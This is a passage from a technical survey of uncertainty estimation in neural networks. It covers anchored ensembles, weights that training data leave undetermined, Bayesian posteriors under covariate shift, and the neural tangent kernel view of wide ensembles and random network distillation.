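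With 20 members and grids of up to $N = 60$, only the ensemble with added prior functions solved the large problems, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Anchoring an ensemble to its initial weights helped little or not at all. Pearce and colleagues had also found in 2018 that anchoring did not beat a regular ensemble on a small pole-balancing task. These results favour placing the prior on outputs, but Osband and colleagues' comparison varied both where the prior acts and how wide it is. They multiplied the fixed network's output by an adjustable constant, which they set to 10, while the anchored version used weights at the ordinary initialisation scale.

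The tests above date from 2018 to 2022, and more recent applied work has cited anchoring without trying it. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained 40 small networks to reproduce a formula from fluid dynamics and withheld part of the input range. The plain ensemble was overconfident in parts of the withheld region, even though its log score there was better than that of an exact Gaussian process. They list anchored ensembles among the remedies for members that become too similar, but the only ensembles they tested were plain ones, with a weight penalty of $10^{-7}$.

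## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Some weights have no effect on any training prediction. The simplest example is the weight on an input that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in pictures of handwritten digits, which is always black. Training data contain no information about this weight, so its final value depends only on the method used to fit the network. If the input is nonzero at test time, that value enters the prediction.

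Take the model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors, and suppose that $x_2 = 0$ throughout training. The likelihood $L$ then depends on $w_1$ alone, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_1, w_2 \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{L(w_1)\,p(w_1)}{\int L(w)\,p(w)\,dw}\; p(w_2).$$

The last factor is the prior, which the data have not changed. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the data also leave the prior unchanged for any first-layer weight of a neural network whose input is always zero in the training data, provided that the prior treats the weight as independent of the others.

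In an ensemble, the gradient of the data loss with respect to $w_2$ is zero, so only a penalty can move this weight. The table shows the weight's value after training in a large ensemble whose members are initialized from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$, and how much variance it adds to the prediction when $x_2 = 1$.

| Method | Value of $w_2$ after training | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | a draw from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 1 |
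| Anchored ensemble | the member's anchor, a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | the member's starting value | 0.1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 in every member | 0 |

The last row assumes that training runs long enough. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of $10^{-4}$, each step shrinks $w_2$ by one part in 100,000. After 50,000 steps, $w_2$ still has 61% of its starting value, and the added variance is 0.037 instead of 0.

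Anchoring gives the right answer here even without noise on the targets, because the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Pearce and colleagues call such weights extrapolation parameters and point out that they also occur beyond the first layer. If a ReLU neuron is inactive at every training input, its outgoing weight doesn't affect the fit to the training data, but it does affect predictions at inputs where the neuron is active.

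### When extra variance moves the average

In a linear model, the spread that remains in $w_2$ affects only the uncertainty of the predictions. Because $w_2$ has mean zero, the average prediction is the same at $x_2 = 1$ as at $x_2 = 0$, and equals the MAP prediction.

This changes when the output is not linear in the weights. Suppose the model is a single ReLU neuron, $f(x) = \max(x_1 + w_2 x_2,\, 0)$, which outputs $x_1$ for every positive training input. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the MAP network has $w_2 = 0$ and still outputs 1. The output averages 4.5 over draws of $w_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The average exceeds 1 because negative draws can lower the output only to 0, while positive draws can raise it without limit.

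Izmailov and colleagues show that if the formerly dead input to a classifier grows without bound, each sampled network's predicted class eventually depends on its random weights and not on the rest of the image. The exception is when those weights leave the top classes nearly tied.

### Bayesian averages on corrupted images

In experiments by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did worse than the deep ensemble on corrupted images, and sometimes worse than a single network. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44% accurate and a single MAP network was 69% accurate, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images.

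To find out why, Izmailov and colleagues trained two kinds of smaller network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One was a convolutional network in the style of LeNet-5, and the other was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They compared HMC with a single MAP network and with an ensemble of ten MAP networks, all trained without data augmentation. The test images were either corrupted versions of the originals or came from a related dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for the MNIST networks.

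HMC was competitive on ordinary test images, but the ensemble beat it on most corruptions. When fog or brightness was added to MNIST images, the convolutional network fell to chance accuracy under HMC with a Laplace prior, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. On house numbers, HMC was almost 20 percentage points behind both the ensemble and the single network. The table gives accuracies from 2021 for the fully connected network on MNIST, including those of mean-field variational inference.

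| Test images | One MAP network | HMC | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brighter | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe added | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

A shortage of samples does not explain the losses, since raising the number of HMC samples from 100 to 1,200 changed the accuracy by about three points at most. Heavier-tailed priors didn't remove the problem either. The lemma suggests that this is because, when the priors on the weights are independent, a weight that the data do not constrain has a posterior equal to its prior, whatever the prior's shape.

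### Dependencies among inputs

Few datasets have many inputs that are always zero, but linear dependencies between inputs have the same effect. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training. The data then determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 2. At the test input $(1.5, 0.5)$, the prediction is

$$1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = (w_1 + w_2) + 0.5\,(w_1 - w_2),$$

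so the undetermined difference adds a variance of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. The MAP estimate sets $w_1 = w_2$, which removes the second term.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the general version for a fully connected first layer with independent Gaussian priors. If all training inputs lie on a plane, the combination of weights perpendicular to that plane keeps its prior distribution, while MAP sets it to zero. They checked this on MNIST by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights matched the prior nearly exactly and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt HMC's accuracy but not the MAP network's. Adding noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected HMC and the MAP network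 about equally.

In a convolutional layer, each weight applies at every position in the image, so no weight is tied to a single dead pixel. The relevant dependencies are those within the small patches the filter covers. This helps explain why HMC performs well on digits shifted sideways, which leaves the patches mostly unchanged, but poorly under random noise, which breaks every dependency.

A very small training set also leaves directions undetermined, even if the test images come from the same source. With 50 MNIST images, the MAP network scored 66.4% and HMC scored 53.4%. With 100 images, the scores were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000, both scored about 90%.

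### Why the ensembles escaped

The ensemble was robust because each member was a MAP network with weights near zero in the directions that the training data leave undetermined. Averaging ten such members adds no spread in those directions.

Small starting weights can also provide this robustness without weight decay. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still competitive, which they attribute to their small starting weights. They then trained networks without weight decay from starting weights drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, with $b$ from 0.001 to 1. Smaller values of $b$ gave better accuracy on most corruptions. In an ordinary ensemble, the initialisation acts as the prior for undetermined weights, and the usual initialisation happens to be narrow.

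Mean-field inference also avoids part of the problem, because it cannot represent the posterior well. When two inputs are always equal, the posterior is narrow in the sum of their weights and wide in the difference, so the weights are strongly negatively correlated. A Gaussian with independent weights cannot be narrow in one of these directions and wide in the other, and fitting it to the data makes it narrow in both. The weight on an input that is always zero is uncorrelated with the others, so mean-field inference keeps its full prior variance, as HMC does.

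Izmailov and colleagues did not test anchored ensembles. Anchored members also keep their prior draws in the same directions, so the members' accuracy should drop in the same way as HMC's if the anchors have the same width as the HMC prior.

### A prior that follows the inputs

The repair that Izmailov and colleagues propose, the EmpCov prior, gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

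where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the training inputs do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The posterior keeps this variance, but it is now too small to do much harm. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior, an older proposal, does the reverse. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so every direction has the same influence on the output. The table compares the two priors on two uncorrelated inputs whose training variances are 1 and 0.01. It shows the variance that the second input contributes to the output under each prior, before and after a corruption raises that input's variance to 1.

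| Prior | Variance of the second weight | Contribution in training | Contribution after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| EmpCov ($\alpha = 1$, $\epsilon$ negligible) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Zellner's g-prior | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Wang and Aitchison suspect that the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales. In images, directions with little variation are probably uninformative, which favours EmpCov.

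EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it hardly helped with fog or brightness. Both shift the average pixel value, which changes a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. A second prior that pulls this sum towards zero greatly improved the results on those two corruptions.

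Neither prior helps in every case. In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to the MNIST training images that matched the class label perfectly but did not predict it at test time. These pixels vary a lot in training, so EmpCov gives them large weights. For the fully connected network, accuracy was 90.8% with the standard prior, 87.0% with EmpCov, and 88.7% with the ensemble.

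### Wide networks whose weights resemble the prior

Undetermined directions become more common as networks grow. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start with a linear network that has one input, $M$ hidden neurons and one output, which they call a 1-$M$-1 network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m v_m\, x.$$

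With $M = 1$ this is the earlier two-weight model. For any $M$ the network computes a straight line through the origin, so it uses $2M$ weights to represent one slope. Suppose unlimited data fix the slope at exactly 1 and each weight has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. By symmetry every weight then has posterior mean zero, and $u_m$ and $v_m$ have covariance $1/M$. The variance of each weight has an exact formula in terms of Bessel functions, which gives the following values.

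| Hidden neurons $M$ | Variance of each weight | Covariance of $u_m$ and $v_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the wide network, each weight taken alone is distributed almost as it is under the prior, even though the data determine the function completely. Its variance differs from the prior variance by about $1/M$, which shrinks more slowly than the $1/M^2$ that Kobialka and colleagues state.

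They extend the analysis to ReLU networks with three results. The first concerns the balance between layers. In a network without bias terms and with the same prior variance $s^2$ everywhere, neighbouring layers with $d_l$ and $d_{l+1}$ weights satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert W_{l+1} \rVert^2 = s^2\,(d_l - d_{l+1})$$

under the posterior. The prior alone would give exactly this difference, so the data must raise or lower the expected squared norm of every layer by the same amount. The reason is the rescaling symmetry, because of which the likelihood favours neither layer.

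The second result is about how duplicate neurons in a network with one hidden layer split the contribution of a single neuron. Near the solutions with the smallest weight norm, their shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution for proportions that add up to 1, with parameter $(p+1)/2$ for $p$ inputs. With two duplicates, each share averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for 5 inputs and 0.05 for 99, so the split becomes more even as inputs are added. The result holds only near these solutions, and the posterior need not be concentrated there. In the linear example with $M = 100$, the smallest squared norm that gives a slope of 1 is 2, but the posterior average of the squared norm is about 198.

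The third result, called prior conformity, concerns directions in weight space along which the training outputs do not change to first order. In a Gaussian approximation around a trained network, the posterior variance along these directions equals the prior variance. A network with 10,000 weights, one output and 1,000 training examples has at least 9,000 linearly independent directions of this kind.

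To check these patterns, Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples from 10,000 separate chains, each starting from its own trained network. Sampling on this scale required small networks, mostly with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. The distributions of weights in the middle layers closely resembled the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. Strong correlations between weights remained, so the data can still constrain the weights jointly even when each weight's own distribution resembles the prior.

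Prior conformity includes two cases that look the same in the distribution of a single weight. Shifting weight between duplicate neurons, as in Rügamer's experiments, changes no prediction at any input. Changing the weight of a dead input doesn't change predictions on the training data, but it does change them elsewhere. The two cases can be told apart only by evaluating the function at new inputs.

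Sampling around trained networks improved predictions on test data from the same source as the training data. On a radar dataset with 351 examples, one chain had a log score of $-0.154$ and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with $-0.292$ and 91.5% for an ensemble of 8,000 networks. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, ten chains scored 82.7%, slightly better than the 82.2% for ten ensemble members. The gain seems largest when data are scarce. These experiments did not include shifted inputs, where the spread in undetermined directions matters most.

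### Warning or noise

Whether the remaining spread in these weights is useful depends on whether the new input matters to the prediction. If random noise lights up a corner pixel in an image of a legible digit, the pixel is irrelevant and its random weight only does harm. But suppose a laboratory value was zero for every patient in a medical model's training data, and a new patient has a high one. An ensemble with weight decay would ignore the value, so its members would not disagree more than usual. The exact posterior would give high uncertainty, which is appropriate if the value might matter.

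Izmailov and colleagues argue that the warning is excessive for mildly corrupted images, because a model with good uncertainty estimates should not be very uncertain about a picture that people still recognise easily. Their log scores and calibration errors support this view. HMC was better than a single MAP network on average, but much worse than the ensemble when the corruption was strong.

Results on out-of-distribution detection support the opposite reading. Wang and Aitchison used the HMC samples of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues and an ensemble of 50 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, to detect images from other datasets by their lower confidence. HMC had an AUROC of 0.874 on house numbers and 0.851 on CIFAR-100 (photographs from 100 other classes), compared with 0.788 and 0.830 for the ensemble. The earlier comparison on house numbers was much closer, at 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for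 the ensemble, so the size of HMC's lead is uncertain.

This lead may not come from the undetermined weights at all. Wang and Aitchison also developed ShiftMatch, which adjusts the features in each layer so that their means and spatial correlations over a batch of test images match those in training. This removes much of the input variation that reaches the undetermined weights, without changing the weights. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and the ensemble's by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted test images, which the other methods do not use. If HMC also detected foreign images through the undetermined weights, ShiftMatch should have made detection worse. Instead, HMC's AUROC rose to 0.920 on house numbers and barely changed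 on CIFAR-100, at 0.848.

The training inputs cannot show whether a pixel that is always black in them would matter when lit. A modeller who chooses the EmpCov prior assumes it would not, and one who chooses $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ assumes it might matter as much as any other pixel. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs, so that the uncertainty can respond to the actual shift.

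## The Gaussian process prior behind very wide ensembles

Training barely moves each weight of a very wide network, so the output stays almost linear in the weights, as exact anchoring requires. One can therefore calculate what an ensemble of infinitely wide networks converges to and compare the result with a Bayesian posterior. The calculation uses two kernels, one describing the functions the networks compute before training and the other describing how training changes them.

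### Two kernels

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, \rho(u_j^\top x),$$

where $\rho$ is the activation function and all the weights start as independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ draws. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the output at the same scale as the network widens. Before training, the output is a sum of $n$ independent random terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the output function becomes a Gaussian process as $n$ grows, with covariance

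$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\rho(u^\top x)\,\rho(u^\top x')\right].$$

The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel is the covariance function of the Gaussian process that a network's prior over functions approaches as its width $n$ grows. The two-weight model $f(x) = uvx$ is the case $n = 1$ with a linear activation. Its slope has an excess kurtosis of 6, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a Gaussian. With $n$ neurons the excess kurtosis is $6/n$, so at 100 neurons the slope's distribution is already almost Gaussian. Neal proved the limit for one hidden layer, and others extended it to deep networks two decades later, as Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) recount in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*.

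The second kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i}.$$

The sum runs over all the weights. It measures how much a gradient step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. For the network above it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \rho(u_j^\top x)\,\rho(u_j^\top x') \;+\; \frac{x^\top x'}{n}\sum_j v_j^2\,\rho'(u_j^\top x)\,\rho'(u_j^\top x').$$

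The first term comes from the output weights $v_j$ and the second from the hidden weights $u_j$. Both are averages over $n$ random neurons, so by the law of large numbers, each converges to the same value for every random start as $n$ grows. The first converges to the NNGP kernel $K$, so the limiting NTK is $K$ plus a contribution from the earlier layers. The same split holds for deeper networks.

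The two kernels generally have different shapes. With ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1, $K$ is 0.5 and $\Theta$ is 1 when the two inputs are equal, but both are 0.16 when the inputs are perpendicular.

The NTK also stays fixed during training. Each derivative contains a factor $1/\sqrt n$, so each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, but together these small changes alter the output substantially. In a linear network with one input and 10,000 hidden neurons, raising the slope by 1 takes an average change of about 0.005 per weight. The derivatives, and therefore $\Theta$, barely change. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) proves for squared-error loss that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, uniformly throughout training.

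### What training does to the starting function

Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps on the squared error. With a fixed $\Theta$, the output at any input $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\Theta_{xX}\left(f_t(X) - y\right),$$

where $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ their labels. The errors at the training inputs decay to zero, and the trained network is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\left(y - f_0(X)\right).$$

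Each member keeps its starting function $f_0$ and adds a correction. The correction cancels the starting error at the training inputs and spreads to other inputs according to $\Theta$. Since $f_0$ is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $K$, the trained networks also follow a Gaussian process. Its mean is $\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}y$, and its variance at $x$ is

$$K_{xx} - 2\,\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}K_{Xx} + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}K_{XX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}.$$

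Sampling from a Gaussian process posterior works in almost the same way. If the prior has kernel $k$ and the labels have no noise, drawing $f_0$ from the prior and adding $k_{xX}k_{XX}^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$ gives an exact posterior sample. This is the anchoring recipe written for functions. It requires the same kernel for the starting function and the correction, but in a wide network the starting function has kernel $K$ and the correction uses $\Theta$.

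Lee and colleagues observed in 2019 that the trained networks cannot be interpreted as samples from a Gaussian process posterior unless the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a multiple of the prior's kernel $K$. Linear networks with one hidden layer meet this condition because their NTK is exactly $2K$, so an ensemble of very wide ones samples the posterior under $K$.

In this limit, ensemble members disagree only because they start as different functions. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that theorists often use a symmetric initialisation that makes the output exactly zero everywhere at the start. Infinitely wide networks that start this way would all learn the same function, so an ensemble of them would show no uncertainty, even far from the data.

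### Adding the missing variance

One remedy, which Lee and colleagues also pointed out, is to train only the last layer. That layer contributes exactly $K$ to the NTK, so the starting function and the correction then share a kernel, but the earlier layers remain random.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a way to train every layer. They change the starting function so that its kernel is $\Theta$ instead of $K$. For each member, the procedure is:

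1. Draw the starting weights $w_0$ as usual.
2. Draw a second set of weights independently from the same distribution, and set its last-layer weights to zero. Call the result $w^*$.
3. Define the fixed function $\delta(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x; w_0)}{\partial w_i}\, w^*_i$.
4. Train $f(x; w) + \delta(x)$ on the data, adjusting $w$ in all layers and leaving $\delta$ alone.

For the network with one hidden layer, step 3 gives $\delta(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j v_j\,\rho'(u_j^\top x)\,\tilde u_j^\top x$, where $\tilde u_j$ are the newly drawn hidden weights.

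Given $w_0$, the function $\delta$ is a sum of the network's derivatives, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian draw. Its covariance is therefore the sum of products of derivatives over all weights outside the last layer, which is $\Theta - K$. In the limit, $\delta$ is also independent of $f_0$, so their covariances add and $f_0 + \delta$ has the kernel $K + (\Theta - K) = \Theta$. The correction still follows $\Theta$, because $\delta$ does not depend on the weights that training adjusts. Each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel $\Theta$.

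If the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, He and colleagues combine the added function with noisy targets and anchoring, and call the combination randomised priors. They anchor each network to its starting weights because the linear approximation holds only near them.

The extra computation is small. According to the appendix of *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, evaluating $\delta$ takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes through the network, but it only has to be done once for each training input if the results are stored. Each ensemble member needs three sets of weights in memory instead of one.

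### Four limits and their order

He and colleagues compare the limiting distributions of four kinds of ensemble. The table gives each distribution at a single input $x$, where $B = \Theta_{xX}(\Theta_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$.

| Ensemble | Layers trained | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (NNGP posterior) | last | $K_{xX}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$ | $K_{xx} - K_{xX}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{Xx}$ |
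| Ordinary deep ensemble, $\sigma^2 = 0$ | all | $By$ | $K_{xx} - 2BK_{Xx} + BK_{XX}B^\top$ |
| Randomised priors, $\sigma^2 > 0$ | all | $By$ | $K_{xx} - 2BK_{Xx} + B(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)B^\top$ |
| With the added function (NTK posterior) | all | $By$ | $\Theta_{xx} - B\,\Theta_{Xx}$ |

Consider one training input with label 1 and one test input. Let $K$ be 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and let the corresponding values of $\Theta$ be 2 and 0.8. The predictions at the test input are as follows.

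| Ensemble | Mean, no noise | Variance, no noise | Variance, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| All layers (with randomised priors if there is noise) | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.802 |
| All layers and the added function | 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.716 |

Without noise, training all the layers corrects the prediction at the test input by $0.8/2 = 0.4$ times the starting error. For a starting function with kernel $K$, a coefficient of 0.5 would leave the least variance, and last-layer training uses that coefficient. Using 0.4 instead adds $(0.5 - 0.4)^2 = 0.01$ to the variance, which raises it from 0.75 to 0.76. The added function has the kernel $\Theta - K$, which is 1 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. Training corrects it with the same coefficient of 0.4, which leaves a variance of $1 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.4^2 = 0.92$. The total variance is $0.76 + 0.92 = 1.68$.

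Both differences are variances, so neither can be negative. He et al. prove more generally that, for any number of inputs, the NTK posterior is at least as uncertain as the ordinary ensemble, which is at least as uncertain as the NNGP posterior. With noise, the same ordering holds with randomised priors in place of the ordinary ensemble.

A larger variance is not necessarily more accurate. If the modeller's prior is the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights, the implied prior over functions has the kernel $K$, and Hron and colleagues proved that a Bayesian network's exact posterior converges to the NNGP posterior as the network widens. In the example, that posterior has variance 0.75. The ordinary ensemble's variance is within 0.01 of this, although its mean is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The repaired ensemble's variance is more than twice as large. The repair therefore makes the ensemble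 an exact posterior under a different prior from the one the random weights imply. The kernel of that prior comes from the architecture and the training dynamics, and a modeller might have no reason to believe in it.

### Four experiments

He and colleagues first tested whether the theory describes networks of finite width. They fitted 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, to 20 points in two clusters, drawn from $y = x \sin x$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The NNGP and NTK kernels have exact formulas for this architecture, so they could plot the NTK posterior beside each ensemble. Only the ensemble with the added function matched the variance of the NTK posterior. The ordinary ensemble, the randomised priors and the NNGP posterior were all overconfident away from the data. In small ensembles the added function made the mean less accurate, because each member contains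 more randomness that training cannot remove.

The second experiment used 2008 flight-delay records in date order. He and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on blocks of 100,000, the first right after the training period and the last starting at the five millionth flight. The ensembles with the added function had slightly worse log scores when the test flights resembled the training flights, and better ones as the shift grew.

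For classification, an ensemble of ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, was trained on MNIST. It was then tested on a mixture of MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, with every prediction on a letter counted as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, its error was over 15% lower than that of ordinary ensembles or randomised priors. On digits alone, its error was about 0.2% higher. The results closely matched those of the exact NTK posterior.

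The fourth experiment trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 alone and on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The added function gave some of the lowest error rates on CIFAR-10 but no clear gain on the mixture.

The appendix suggests that the scale of the labels matters a great deal in such comparisons. He et al. treat classification as regression on a target of $\kappa$ for the right class and 0 for the others. A larger $\kappa$ leads to more confident predictions. For the main CIFAR-10 result, they tuned $\kappa$ separately for each method. With one untuned value for all methods, the pattern reversed, and the added function did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and better on the mixture.

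These results could arise simply because a wider distribution helps on unfamiliar inputs and hurts on familiar ones. They don't show that matching a posterior brings a further benefit. In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer could not see where any benefit of the posterior interpretation would come from. Another asked why samples from a valid posterior should have a worse log score on flights without a shift. A prior that is too wide for the problem would worsen the score on those flights.

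### Observation noise and the prior mean

The method for noisy labels assumes that a network with a penalty towards its starting weights stays close to its linear approximation. Researchers had used this assumption for years without a proof, because the standard argument relied on the training error decaying to zero, which a penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues supplied the proof by showing that the gradient of the penalised loss decays instead. With the penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$, a wide network ends at

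$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_{xX}\left(\Theta_{XX} + \beta I\right)^{-1}\left(y - f_0(X)\right).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ takes the place of the noise variance in a Gaussian process posterior. A single trained member's prediction is the posterior mean under the kernel $\Theta$, with noise variance $\beta$ and prior mean $f_0$.

The spread across members is still not a posterior variance. In the one-point example with $\beta = 0.25$, it is 0.771, below even the NNGP posterior's 0.800. Leaving the targets unchanged reduces the variance, as it does in an anchored linear model.

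He and colleagues warn in their appendix that one cannot expect the linear approximation to hold throughout training if the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, as ordinary weight decay does. The formulas above therefore describe ensembles trained without a penalty, or with one that pulls each network's weights towards their starting values, but not ensembles trained with ordinary weight decay, which is the most common method.

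Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also let the modeller choose the prior mean. They train the shifted network $f(x; w) - f(x; w_0) + m(x)$, where $m$ is any fixed function. This network equals $m$ before training, so an infinitely wide one trains to the posterior mean under that prior mean for any random initialization. With $m = 0$, one such network gives the same prediction as the average of many ordinary ensemble members. Shifting also makes all members' predictions identical, so their spread cannot be used to estimate uncertainty.

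To show how a chosen prior mean can help, they trained a network on one synthetic regression problem and used the trained network as $m$ for a second problem that had only its slow variation in common with the first. Test error was lower than with a zero prior mean, most clearly with 20 or fewer training points. This places a prior directly on functions, but the modeller chooses only its mean, since the covariance is still the architecture's NTK.

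### Cross-entropy loss

The theory needs a further condition for classifiers, which usually train on cross-entropy. With one-hot labels, fitting the data perfectly requires infinite output scores, so the weights eventually move far from their initial values and the kernel changes. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that penalising the weights' distance from their initial values keeps the kernel fixed, however weak the penalty, provided that the network is wide enough. The same holds without a penalty if every class has a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the probability.

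Plenk and colleagues describe each trained classifier as a MAP estimate in function space, under a Gaussian process prior with kernel $\Theta$ and a mean that depends on the classifier's starting function. The ensemble is then a collection of MAP estimates under different prior means. In regression, such estimates can be exact posterior samples if the starting kernel is right and the targets contain the right noise, but this result relies on Gaussian noise and does not carry over to class labels. Plenk and colleagues therefore distinguish the ensemble's uncertainty from Bayesian uncertainty. Their formula still lets them sample the trained networks without training any, and the samples closely matched ensembles they had trained.

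### Random network distillation

The variance formula for ordinary wide ensembles does not contain the labels, so in this limit one can measure the ensemble's disagreement without solving the original problem. Random network distillation similarly uses only the training inputs. It trains a predictor network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, and takes the remaining error at a new input as a sign of novelty. Reinforcement learning researchers have used it to direct exploration.

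*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resemblance is exact at infinite width. Before training, the error is the difference between two independent random networks, so its kernel is $K + K = 2K$. Training reduces this error as it reduces the starting error of any wide network. The remaining squared error is therefore, on average, twice the variance of an ordinary ensemble. In the one-point example, it averages 1.52, twice the ensemble variance of 0.76.

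In practice, people use a single pair of networks with many outputs. At infinite width the outputs become independent even though they share all their hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average squared error over $k$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $k + 1$ separately trained networks.

They then change the target network to the function $\delta$ of He and colleagues, so that the error follows the posterior. This function is built from the predictor's derivatives at its starting weights. Its kernel is $\Theta - K$, so the starting error has the kernel $\Theta$, and the error after training is an exact sample from the NTK posterior minus the posterior mean. The squared error no longer needs to be halved, and in the example it averages 1.68. Adding one output's error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample, so a network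 with $k$ outputs gives $k$ independent samples.

Zanger and colleagues checked both results on synthetic data with 10 training and 5,000 test points in three dimensions, comparing 512 separate networks with one network of 512 outputs. The discrepancy fell steeply as the layers widened. This confirms the equivalence on a small problem, but the test doesn't measure the quality of either estimate. The method also depends on outputs that share hidden layers without influencing one another, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to the absence of feature learning. Apollonio and colleagues consider this independence a drawback of the infinite-width limit, because modellers usually want related outputs to share information.

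### Disagreement between finite networks

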